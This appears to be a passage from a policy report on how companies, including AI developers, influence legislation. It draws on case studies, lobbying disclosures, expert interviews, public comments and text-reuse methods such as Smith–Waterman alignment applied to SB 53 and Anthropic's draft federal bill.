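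This is the bundling that the agenda-setter model predicts. A president who disliked the exemption had to choose between accepting it and risking a shutdown. The exposure had reduced the number of votes for the bill, but its supporters no longer needed to pass it on its own.

Lipton and Protess also describe a case in which industry drafting may have improved a bill. The House committee wanted to exempt swaps between affiliates of the same corporate group from new rules. Michael Bopp, a lawyer for nonfinancial companies that use swaps to protect themselves against price changes, said congressional aides had asked him for a draft. He said he wrote it to "limit the scope" of the exemption because the aides feared abuse. The committee adopted his text with one slight wording change. A text-matching program would flag Bopp's paragraph just as it would Citigroup's, although by his account his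 narrowed an exemption and Citigroup's widened one. Bopp was a paid advocate, but comparing his text with the draft the aides had before he changed it would test his account.

### Amazon and state privacy law

In March 2021 Virginia passed a law that lets residents see, correct and delete the personal data that companies hold about them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The following month The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021) repeated a report by the news site Protocol that Amazon had originally written the bill, with input from Microsoft. Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra confirmed Amazon's authorship that November in *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, a Reuters investigation that drew on confidential company documents.

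Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy services, writes that a contract lobbyist for Amazon handed the finished bill to the office of Senator David Marsden, and that an Amazon manager then testified that the bill would make Virginia a leader in consumer privacy. Virginia's disclosure records, published by VPAP, list $163,914 in lobbying expenses for Amazon in the year before the law, including $54,000 for an outside firm, but they don't show that Amazon delivered a bill. Private Internet Access' *Amazon has Been Lobbying Hard Against Privacy Protections* reports that Amazon also raised its political donations in the state from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, and that consumer advocates heard of the bill only shortly before it passed.

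The options that lost support were a right for individuals to sue and a general duty to ask permission before collecting data. Virginia's residents still gained rights, because the state had no comparable law before. California had passed a privacy law in 2018, so a stricter law was an option in Virginia too, but nobody has shown that Virginia's legislators would have chosen one without Amazon's involvement.

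Virginia's model then spread to other states. The Markup examined bills, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states and found 14 with privacy bills that used the same framework as Virginia's or a weaker one. It found direct signs of industry involvement in at least five bills. Large-scale studies that search bills for shared wording could trace bills like these back to Virginia's, but they would need Amazon's draft to trace Virginia's bill to the company. Legislators can also copy an existing law without meeting a lobbyist, so Amazon's later efforts may have played no part in the bills in some of the 14 states.

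Amazon's files contain other claimed successes. Dastin and colleagues counted more than three dozen bills in 25 states that the company had killed or undermined. In Washington, its home state, it won so many changes to a 2017 law on face and voice data that the law had "little, if any" impact. As with BAT, these claims come partly from lobbyists writing about their own work.

Amazon failed to stop California's 2018 privacy law, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Amazon Lobbyists Fighting Against Consumer Privacy Protections*. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put his own privacy measure to the voters, and he agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law in time. Blocking the bill would therefore have left companies facing a ballot measure that they liked even less and that legislators would have found much harder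 to amend later.

Reuters (2021) reported that five members of Congress called for a federal privacy law after its investigation. Amazon responded that it also preferred a federal law to a "patchwork" of state rules, according to the Lincoln Daily News. Both sides could ask for federal legislation while wanting very different laws.

### What carries over to AI

OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said he modelled his plan for matching state AI laws on the privacy campaign. At least one state, Illinois, has made the AI template stricter by adding outside audits, whereas The Markup found privacy bills that matched Virginia's or were weaker.

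Developers have also tried to attach favourable provisions to larger bills, or have benefited when others did. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was part of a budget bill, much as the swaps exemption was part of a spending bill. But senators voted on the moratorium separately and removed it. The swaps exemption might have fared worse if it had also faced a separate vote.

Anthropic's draft federal bill also resembles BAT's idea of changing how officials decide. Under the bill, courts would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. That would tilt the comparison towards the company, as BAT hoped cost-benefit analysis would. BAT's internal papers show that it wanted this advantage in order to stop particular health laws. No such papers from Anthropic are public, so the resemblance in the bill's text is not evidence of the same motive.

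*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a different lesson from tobacco. Cigarette companies distorted public understanding even when good evidence was available, so the report asks for independent checks on what AI developers publish. These checks would be needed even if every developer were honest, because outsiders cannot tell whether a report is honest just by reading it.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker on evidence of harm. Researchers could count deaths from smoking, and lawsuits later revealed what the companies had hidden. Many of the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, so tobacco's history cannot show whether an AI developer that asks for more evidence is stalling.

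AI also changes much faster than tobacco products. A delayed tobacco law still applies to much the same cigarettes, but a two-year delay to an AI law would span several generations of models. A developer could lose every final vote and still benefit from delaying the law through the years that mattered most to it. However, a technical threshold that a company writes into law may become useless to everyone, including that company, before the law takes effect.

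AI developers disagree in public more than the companies in these cases did. BAT built a coalition partly to hide its own interest, and Citigroup prepared its key paragraphs with other big banks. By contrast, Anthropic publicly disagreed with Google and OpenAI over audits in Massachusetts. Such disagreements don't bring an option into the debate if all the developers dislike it, because none of them has a reason to mention it.

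Companies in other industries have also called for or supported regulation. Amazon testified in favour of a privacy law, and Citigroup called itself a strong supporter of Dodd-Frank. Tobacco companies offered governments Codentify, their own system for tracking cigarettes to catch smugglers. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* quotes a 2003 BAT document that called it "VITAL for Big Tobacco to be involved in shaping final regulation". The companies promoted Codentify because they feared the cost of improved tax stamps that they would not control.

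Some AI developers have gone further than this. Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block its releases, and OpenAI supported a California law that exposes it to lawsuits. Judging such requests requires knowing what else officials could have adopted at the time. Codentify stopped looking like cooperation once someone compared it with the tax stamps. Similarly, OpenAI's support for testing by a federal agency looks generous if the alternative was no testing, but cautious if officials could have required a licence.

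Researchers who study AI using categories of corporate influence from other industries may also miss influence that never became public. The tobacco, Citigroup and Amazon cases are well known because somebody sued, or because emails and company files reached reporters. A company that gave its advice by telephone, or whose files stayed private, would not be among them. A method that finds all three cases has therefore been shown to work only where records came out, and may still miss a conversation in which an official decides not to write a bill.

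## What public records, interviews and press coverage can show

Researchers rarely get internal files like BAT's or Citigroup's, so most studies of AI lobbying start from records that companies and governments publish. In the United States, the main record is the quarterly lobbying report. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires one from each company with its own federal lobbyists and from each lobbying firm it hires.

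### One report, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers April to June. In those months, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft AI law, and the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. The report doesn't show what Anthropic told officials about the draft or the order.

The first lines of the filing identify who lobbied and for whom. Anthropic is both the "registrant" and the client because its own staff did the lobbying. If it had hired a firm, the firm would be the registrant and Anthropic the client.

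A hired firm reports its lobbying income on line 12, and a company reports its lobbying expenses on line 13, both rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic's expenses were $1.97 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The company reports only a single total, so nobody outside it can tell how much was spent lobbying on safety rules and how much on other issues, such as electricity for data centres.

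On line 14, the company states how it worked out the total. In its report for January to March, Anthropic (2026) used Method A, which counts contacts with federal officials and the work of preparing for them. Method C follows tax law and also counts lobbying of state legislatures and attempts to sway the public. Two companies that report the same total may therefore have done quite different things.

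Line 15 of the form gives a general issue code, and line 16 lists the specific issues under that code. Anthropic used seven codes, including computers, defence, health and labour. Its computer entry has nine broad phrases, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight", followed by an export-control rule, the defence and budget bills, and 12 other numbered bills. The entry does not name the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which had no bill number yet. Anthropic could properly have covered any talks about the draft with the phrase "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". The form therefore records the least detail about lobbying while a bill is still a draft, which is when a company has the most to gain from supplying text.

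Anthropic also repeats the whole computer entry under science and lists two children's safety bills a third time under consumer issues. A bill that fits three codes appears three times no matter how little time the lobbyists spent on it, so counting mentions is a poor measure of effort.

Anthropic names the House, the Senate, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on line 17. Its report for the previous quarter did not name Commerce or the Treasury. Anthropic's lobbyists may have contacted Commerce about the department's June order or about controls on chip exports, which Commerce also runs and Anthropic also lists. The form does not link agencies to subjects, and filers don't have to say which officials their lobbyists met.

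Line 18 lists seven lobbyists. The earlier report gives the former government posts of the three who were new. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. People do not count as a client's lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who phones a senator once a month is therefore not listed, and Meta would not have had to name Mark Zuckerberg for drafting the White House Accord.

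The remaining lines of the form cover foreign owners, changes of address and lobbyists' criminal convictions. The form has no line for whether Anthropic supported or opposed a bill, or whether it gave anyone legislative text. It also doesn't cover most policy papers and public campaigns. Separate travel filings revealed the trip that took congressional aides to Austin.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, when the company spent $890,000, is less detailed than Anthropic's. Its full entry under computers is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright", and the report lists no bills. That quarter, Republican lawmakers were circulating language to override state AI laws, a step OpenAI had asked for in March 2025, and President Trump signed his order against such laws. The report shows that OpenAI's lobbyists contacted both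 chambers and the White House, but not whether they brought up state laws. The vague entry may be legal, because the Act requires bill numbers only where practicable and unintroduced language has none.

### What the developers spend

The second quarter of 2026 allows the fullest comparison between companies. The amounts come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web.

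| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter and OpenAI about $1 million, both records at the time (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Meta's spending, by contrast, fell from $7.1 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) to $5.9 million in the third, which was still the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

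Combined lobbying totals for several companies need more care, because published figures can differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, put spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, put the total for the same companies and quarter at just under $6 million.

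If $7.5 million was a rise of 23%, POGO's figure for the second quarter was about $6.1 million, but the three companies' amounts in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO's figures are therefore about $1.6 million higher than the table's totals in both quarters. POGO may have added the income that hired firms report for these clients, which could explain the gap. A company's own expenses are supposed to include what it pays such firms, so adding the two sets of reports can count the same money twice.

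Other totals depend on similar choices. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations, but Fortune described it as spending by the companies. Bloomberg Government calculated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. If a client pays a firm $100,000 to lobby on AI, taxes and immigration, the firm reports only the total, so anyone calculating such a figure must decide how much of the payment to count as AI work.

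### Why a large bill need not mean much influence

Companies tend to spend more on lobbying when they are under political pressure. POGO links the third-quarter rise to criticism from both parties and the prospect of regulation. A developer facing a dozen hostile bills may hire ten lobbyists and still lose, while one that faces no threat has little need to spend.

Influence can even grow as spending falls. Suppose a developer spends $2 million in one quarter fighting a state licensing bill, and loses. Legislators in other states notice how hard it fought and leave licences out of their own bills. A year later, with no licensing bill to fight, the developer spends $200,000 a quarter. Spending records would show a 90% drop, even though its earlier campaign is the reason the other states' bills omit licences.

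Some of the most useful lobbying is cheap. In the year before Virginia passed its privacy law, Amazon reported spending about as much on lobbying there as Meta spent on federal lobbying every two days in early 2026, at the rate Fortune gives. Federal totals under Method A don't include state spending like this.

The totals also combine spending by companies with different policy goals. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, whose published federal proposals are stricter than OpenAI's, reported more spending than OpenAI in each of the first two quarters. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted $180 million in campaign donations, including money from Anthropic, which has backed a group that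 supports regulation.

Lobbying reports are still good evidence of where a company directs its attention. They show when it first sent lobbyists to Washington, roughly how many it employs and which agencies it approached. If a company's reports never mention the Treasury, anyone who claims that it pressed the Treasury to drop a proposal has to explain the omission.

### Registers, meeting records and document requests in Europe

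Lobbyists in Brussels must join the EU's Transparency Register before they can meet commissioners and other senior officials. Each organisation reports its annual lobbying costs as a range and lists the EU laws it tracks. The register's definition of lobbying is broader than the American one and includes position papers, commissioned research and public campaigns meant to influence EU policy. But organisations estimate their own costs, and the register's staff can check only some entries.

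Senior Commission officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists, and members of the European Parliament have to do the same. A published entry typically gives the date, the organisation and a few words on the subject. Outsiders can ask for the minutes and any documents exchanged, though officials may black out names and commercial secrets or refuse the request.

| Record | Amount spent | Position taken | Text supplied | Official met |
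|---|---|---|---|---|
| US quarterly report | Yes | No | No | Only the chamber or agency |
| EU Transparency Register | In a band, yearly | Rarely | No | No |
| Published EU meetings | No | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Document requests | No | Often | Often | Often |

The European Commission's record of its 2022 meeting with OpenAI about the AI Act mentioned only a concern about the high-risk label. Only TIME's document requests revealed which amendment OpenAI wanted dropped. TIME published OpenAI's white paper just after Parliament had adopted its position, too late for anyone to answer OpenAI's argument before that vote.

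The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so nobody could have used it to get Anthropic's October draft bill from the congressional offices that had a copy. The public saw the draft only because someone leaked it. State laws on public access to legislators' files vary.

### Asking experts

Interviews can provide information that no disclosure form requires. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society about what regulatory capture would look like in AI and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen named agenda-setting, by which Wei and colleagues mean that companies play up some problems or data and play down others, and so get officials to see an issue their way. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying legislators directly.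 Ten named influence over academics who then advise officials, and nine named the selective release of information. Seven mentioned the status that companies enjoy with officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

This is decent evidence that people who follow AI policy closely see agenda-setting happening. It does not show that agenda-setting is a stronger force than lobbying, because the numbers of experts who named each differ by only two. It also does not show how often either succeeds, since an expert could have named agenda-setting after watching companies try to change the subject for a year and fail.

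The choice of experts also limits what the interviews can show. Wei and colleagues did not include people from industry as a group. A developer's policy staff might have described the same briefing, perhaps correctly, as an answer to an official's question. People who agree to an interview about capture probably worry about it more than most. If several of the 15 experts were thinking of the same news story, their accounts are not independent. A congressional aide who had dropped a provision after a meeting, and could explain why, would provide better evidence about a particular bill than all 17 experts.

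Wei and colleagues list 15 ways companies can influence policy, including private threats, such as a warning of lawsuits or damage to an official's reputation. They judged threats less relevant in the United States and left them out of their discussion. They made that judgment in 2024, before the AI industry's large campaign groups existed. The study therefore provides no evidence either way on whether legislators now drop bills because they fear what a developer might do.

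People close to a decision can miss influence on it altogether, as European Commission staff did with British American Tobacco's campaign. Outside experts are likely to know even less unless internal files become public.

### Counting cases in the press

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. They found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

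The most common kinds were "narrative capture" and "elusion of law". Narrative capture was mainly the claim that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. Elusion of law covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

The list of patterns is useful because a later researcher could apply it to articles from 2026 and compare the results. The counts are harder to interpret, because journalists can quote a speech they attend but hear about a private draft only if somebody tells them. Suppose that around one summit companies gave 50 speeches against regulation and sent officials 50 private drafts, and that reporters wrote about 30 of the speeches and one of the drafts. A study of the articles would find speeches 30 times as common as drafts, although the numbers were equal. Narrative capture may have had the highest count partly for this reason, and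 partly because executives and ministers go to summits to make speeches.

A count of cases in articles can also include the same act by a company more than once, because one open letter can be counted as a case in each article that discusses it.

When a newspaper quotes a minister saying that a rule would hold back innovation, the quotation does not show whether the minister picked up that view from a lobbyist, has long held it, or reached it through sound analysis. The category "elusion of law" is less closely related to which options officials consider. For example, a company that trains a model on copyrighted books and defends this in court as fair use is testing an existing law, and may have no effect on future legislation.

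All 27 categories are patterns of capture, so the count isn't offset by cases in which a company asked for a stricter rule or lobbied hard and lost. A similar search of 100 articles about hospitals or environmental groups would help interpret the result. If it found just as many attempts to frame a debate, the 249 cases would reflect politics in general more than AI companies in particular.

In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers accept that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of a say, though they add that such attempts seem to hint at that loss. The articles are weak evidence for this link, because they were not chosen to show what officials would have done without those attempts.

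### What companies put in writing to agencies

American agencies planning a rule usually have to invite written public comments and consider them. A company with a large staff could overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else has time to check, a danger the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington completed in November 2026, looks for signs of information capture in comments on AI.

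The researchers began with 13,698 comments on 40 dockets from 10 federal agencies. A docket is the file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. They excluded copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. That left 2,664. An AI model then picked out the sources each comment cited. In tests, about four in five of its extractions were correct, which is accurate enough to show large differences between groups unless the errors fell mostly on one of them.

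Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared the groups' comments at equal length. Using their model, they estimate that a business comment of typical length has about four citations. The last column multiplies that figure by each group's ratio.

| Author of the comment | Citations relative to a business | Estimated citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
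| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

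In these dockets, comments from universities and advocacy groups contained far more outside evidence per page than comments from companies. This counts against the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. If companies were winning by overwhelming officials with research that only companies could master, their comments should contain the most research.

The finding has limits even within the comment process. Holding length constant is the right way to compare styles, but commenters can overwhelm an agency with long comments as well as many comments, and the comparison removes the effect of length. Businesses sent more comments than any other group, 709 of the 2,664. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so a company may leave legal citations to its association. The business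 group includes firms of every kind, and the results do not separate out frontier developers.

Developers can inform officials without citing a source. For example, a developer's account of an unpublished test in which its model helped find a software flaw may be the most important page in the docket, even if it has no footnote.

The researchers suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, because the companies' citations are thin. This goes further than their data, since they did not study what the citations were for. They also say civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen officials' choices, because those groups cite many kinds of source. But the data do not record which policies each comment supports. A group that cited 30 sources in favour of licensing and none for any other policy could narrow the choice as much as a company's three-page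 case for voluntary standards.

None of this evidence covers private communication between developers and officials. The dockets therefore can't show why a developer's comments are thin. The company may see little point in writing a careful comment because it can brief the Commerce Secretary in person, or it may just not have tried very hard.

The researchers also could not test whether comments changed anything, since many of the 40 dockets have not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies did not change the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them, and Love thinks this helps the agencies defend their rules in court.

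### What better disclosure would cost

Adding a box to the quarterly report for the company's position on each bill would take almost no work. Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin already collect this information, which Thieme used in his study of gatekeeping. But the position alone can mislead. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and a form marked "support" would not have shown what the company first asked the bill's authors to remove. Companies could also register support for a bill because they had already weakened it.

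Requiring lobbying reports to name the congressional office contacted would help more. Anthropic's report would then show whether its lobbyists met Obernolte's or Trahan's staff before June. The European Commission already discloses similar information about its senior officials' meetings. One drawback is that aides may avoid unpopular groups if the meetings become public, and a legislator who hears only from uncontroversial groups has fewer options to consider.

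The most informative reform would be to publish the text that outsiders supply. The European Parliament already requires the member who leads on a bill to list the organisations that gave input, but not what they sent. A stronger rule could require a bill's sponsor to publish outside drafts and amendments on the day the bill is introduced. The rule should cover developers, unions, safety groups and donor-funded fellows alike, because otherwise drafting would move to whoever was exempt.

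Under such a rule, the House committee that passed the swaps bill would have seen Citigroup's paragraphs before voting, which mattered to at least one member, Representative Kildee. In 2026, legislators in the states with similar chatbot bills could have learned whether Google or anyone else had supplied the exemption for chatbots inside other services.

The main drawback is lost candour. Staff who know that every draft will become public may ask for fewer of them, and small offices need the help most. Companies would also do more by telephone. A lobbyist can't easily dictate 70 lines, but could dictate the two or so that contained Citigroup's crucial exemption. Some text, such as a draft describing an unrepaired weakness in a model, should stay private for a while, and somebody would have to decide which text qualifies. A rule that covered public campaigns would also face a harder test under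 the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying disclosure law in 1954 only after reading it narrowly to cover direct communication with Congress.

Publishing outside text when a bill is introduced would also be too late for some purposes. Anthropic's October draft was not a bill, so the rule would not have covered it until a member introduced a version. And if staff drop a licence from their plans because they expect a developer to fight it, there is no outside text to publish. Wei and colleagues seem to recognise a similar problem. They recommend more transparency for lobbying and donations, but for agenda-setting they mainly suggest involving outsiders earlier and making companies report information that officials can check.

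Developers could also publish what they send to legislators before any law requires it. Critics could respond to the wording of Anthropic's public letter on SB 1047, but they couldn't do the same for its federal draft until it leaked. A company that published every draft while its competitors kept theirs private would reveal its negotiating position, so the companies have a good reason to agree to publish together.

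## Comparing what companies asked for with what was adopted

When a developer's draft does become public, as Anthropic's federal bill did in October 2026, researchers can compare it with the laws legislators write. Studies of text reuse look for the same or very similar wording in two documents. Studies of preference attainment measure how close the final policy came to what each group asked for, regardless of wording.

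### Scoring two clauses

Most text reuse studies of American legislation have used the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman devised in 1981 to compare DNA and protein sequences. It finds the best local alignment, the pair of passages in two texts that match most closely. Two 300-page bills can therefore produce a strong match even if they share only one paragraph.

The algorithm fills in a table, with the words of one text down the side and the words of the other across the top. Each cell holds the best score of any matching passage that ends at that pair of words. Suppose that a matching word earns 2 points, and that a mismatch or a skipped word costs 1. The score in row *i* and column *j* is then

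H(*i*, *j*) = max { 0, H(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*, H(*i*−1, *j*) − 1, H(*i*, *j*−1) − 1 }

where *s* is 2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. H is 0 along the outer edges. The term with *s* pairs the two words, and the terms after it skip a word in one text or the other. The 0 lets the algorithm give up on a passage that has stopped matching and start afresh.

While California's legislature was working on SB 53, the threshold for a catastrophe in the bill went from "more than 100 people" to "more than 50 people". Those two phrases produce this table:

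| | more | than | 50 | people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **more** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **than** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **100** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **people** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The highest score, 5, is in the bottom right corner. "People" matches "people", so the score there is the 3 diagonally above it plus 2. Reading back along the diagonal gives the alignment, which has three matches worth 6 points and loses 1 point for the changed number.

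Identical phrases would have scored 8. The algorithm doesn't account for a word's legal effect, so halving the death toll lowers the score no more than replacing "than" with another word. "More than 50 people" and "at least 51 persons" set the same threshold but score 0 because they share no words.

### From one clause to half a million bills

Researchers in the University of Chicago's Data Science for Social Good programme used the algorithm to build the Legislative Influence Detector, which searches American state bills for text that lobbyists wrote. It drew on more than 500,000 bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation, according to a description that the blogger Patrick Durusau reposted.

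The full table is too slow to compute at that scale. Comparing a 1,000-word model bill with one 5,000-word state bill takes 5 million cells, so comparing it with half a million such bills would take 2.5 trillion. According to InformationWeek's *Data for Good*, the detector therefore first uses a fast search engine to pick the 100 most promising documents, then runs the alignment only on those.

Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* points out that simple word-counting methods compare whole documents and would struggle to find one page by a lobbyist in a 900-page bill, whereas the Smith–Waterman algorithm would find it. But the shortcut runs the algorithm only on the first 100 bills, and a long bill with one borrowed page may not be among them.

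*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used a computer program to compare nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states with model legislation. It found that over eight years, legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

On those figures, about 1% of the bills were copies, and roughly 21% of the copies passed. These percentages don't show how much the model bills mattered, which would depend on how often similar bills pass without a model and whether the sponsors would otherwise have written bills of their own. A count of bills copied almost whole also leaves out any bill that borrowed a single clause, and in the Citigroup case a clause of about two lines had most of the effect.

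Political scientists have used the same approach to study which legislators copy lobbyists' text. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin, compares state legislation from 1995 to 2013 with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a business lobbying group that brings companies together with mostly conservative legislators. In an earlier article, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators relied more on ALEC's bills when they had little staff, time or experience. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy to busy allies, and suggests looking for AI developers' text first in part-time legislatures.

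In Europe, journalists, programmers and privacy activists launched a website called LobbyPlag in 2013. It compared lobbying papers from Amazon, eBay and others with the amendments that members of the European Parliament had proposed to the data protection law that became the GDPR. Some amendments repeated the papers nearly word for word. The Parliament publishes amendments with their sponsors' names, so LobbyPlag could show which members had proposed a company's text, including text that never became law. Even a rejected amendment of this kind is good evidence that the company had access to the member who proposed it.

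LobbyPlag's team also rated thousands of amendments by whether they would strengthen or weaken data protection. No text-matching program does this, and without such ratings, a count of copied passages doesn't distinguish clauses that protect people from those that expose them.

### Copying without a lobbyist

Legislators also copy from each other. Bob Lannon, a developer at the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, said in StateScoop's *Researchers develop new program for tracking influence in state bills* that they have long reused language from failed bills to save drafting time. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp's *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation* compared the text of bills in Congress and found passages from earlier bills in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

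In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) treated shared wording as a sign that two bills propose similar policies. They found more shared wording between bills whose sponsors had similar ideologies and between states that tend to adopt each other's policies, and both patterns would appear even without lobbying.

When a company's paper and a bill share wording, both may have taken it from an older law. Standard clauses, such as one that keeps the rest of an act in force if a court strikes down part of it, match almost everywhere, so these matches do not show whether the company had influence.

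Often there is no company draft to compare with the adopted text. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, by Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, describes LobbyBack, a program that groups bills that share text and reconstructs the version they seem to have in common. It could reconstruct the probable common text of the six state chatbot bills that departed from Oregon's law in the same places, but it would not show whether Google, a trade group or a legislator wrote that text.

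### When the words change but the meaning doesn't

Word matching has never worked on paraphrased text, but paraphrasing a bill used to take a lawyer's time. Now a lobbyist or an aide can have a language model rewrite a whole draft, keeping its legal effect, at almost no cost. The reason may be innocent, such as fitting a company's text to a legislature's drafting style. But if a study finds fewer copied bills in 2026 than in 2018, researchers can't tell from that whether legislators are copying less or rewriting more.

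Language models could also produce matching text that nobody copied. If aides in two states ask the same model to draft a chatbot bill, they may get very similar definitions without hearing from a lobbyist or each other.

One way to catch paraphrases is to keep the alignment but change the scoring, so that "people" and "persons" earn nearly the full 2 points. A more common way is to have a language model turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists **u** and **v** is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

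cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, the denominator is 5 × 5 = 25, and the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96.

Embeddings can match "at least 51 persons" with "more than 50 people". But they also tend to place "the agency may block a release" close to "the agency may not block a release", because both are about the same thing. Similarly, they tend to place a sentence with a threshold of 50 deaths close to the same sentence with a threshold of 500, even though the two would make very different laws.

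In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, first posted in 2023, Aswin Suresh and colleagues compared lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches. They measured similarity of meaning and also tested for entailment, or whether one statement follows from another, which can separate support from opposition. No list of true links between lobbies and members existed, so they checked their results against members' retweets of lobby groups and published meetings with them. Given one lobby-member pair with a known link and one without, their best method would rank the linked pair higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

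The program's matches are useful for choosing what to read, but too weak to support an accusation. Even a much more accurate program would produce mostly false alarms, because real borrowing is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 pairs of clauses involve borrowing, and that a program catches 80 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would flag 80 real cases and 999 false ones, and someone would have to read them all to tell which were real. Some of the matches that looked real would still come from members who agreed with a lobby for their own reasons.

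### SB 53 and Anthropic's federal draft

The threshold in Anthropic's federal draft is a good test case because Anthropic's Anthony Cimino has said the company took it directly from California law.

The table compares how three texts define "catastrophic risk". The July version of SB 53 comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing. The September version comes from the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a September 11 hearing. The federal draft comes from a quotation in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), which omits a few words before "property".

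| | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | SB 53, September 5, 2025 | Anthropic's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | "large developer" | "frontier developer" | "frontier developer" |
| What | "foundation model" | "frontier model" | "frontier model" |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage over $1 billion to | "rights in money or property" | "property" | "property" |
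| Arising from | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "a single incident" | "a single incident" |

The first 33 words of the definition, up to "people", are identical in the September text and the federal draft, so they score 66 under the rules above. The July text differs from both in three words, "large", "foundation" and "100", and scores 57 against each. A program that flagged every score above 50 would link all three texts but would not show who copied whom.

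The small differences are more informative, and they support Cimino's account. Every change that California made between July and September also appears in Anthropic's draft, and none of the replaced July wording does. Whoever drafted the federal definition almost certainly worked from the September text or from something based on it, such as the finished law. Anthropic circulated its draft about a year after California passed SB 53, so the law cannot have copied that draft.

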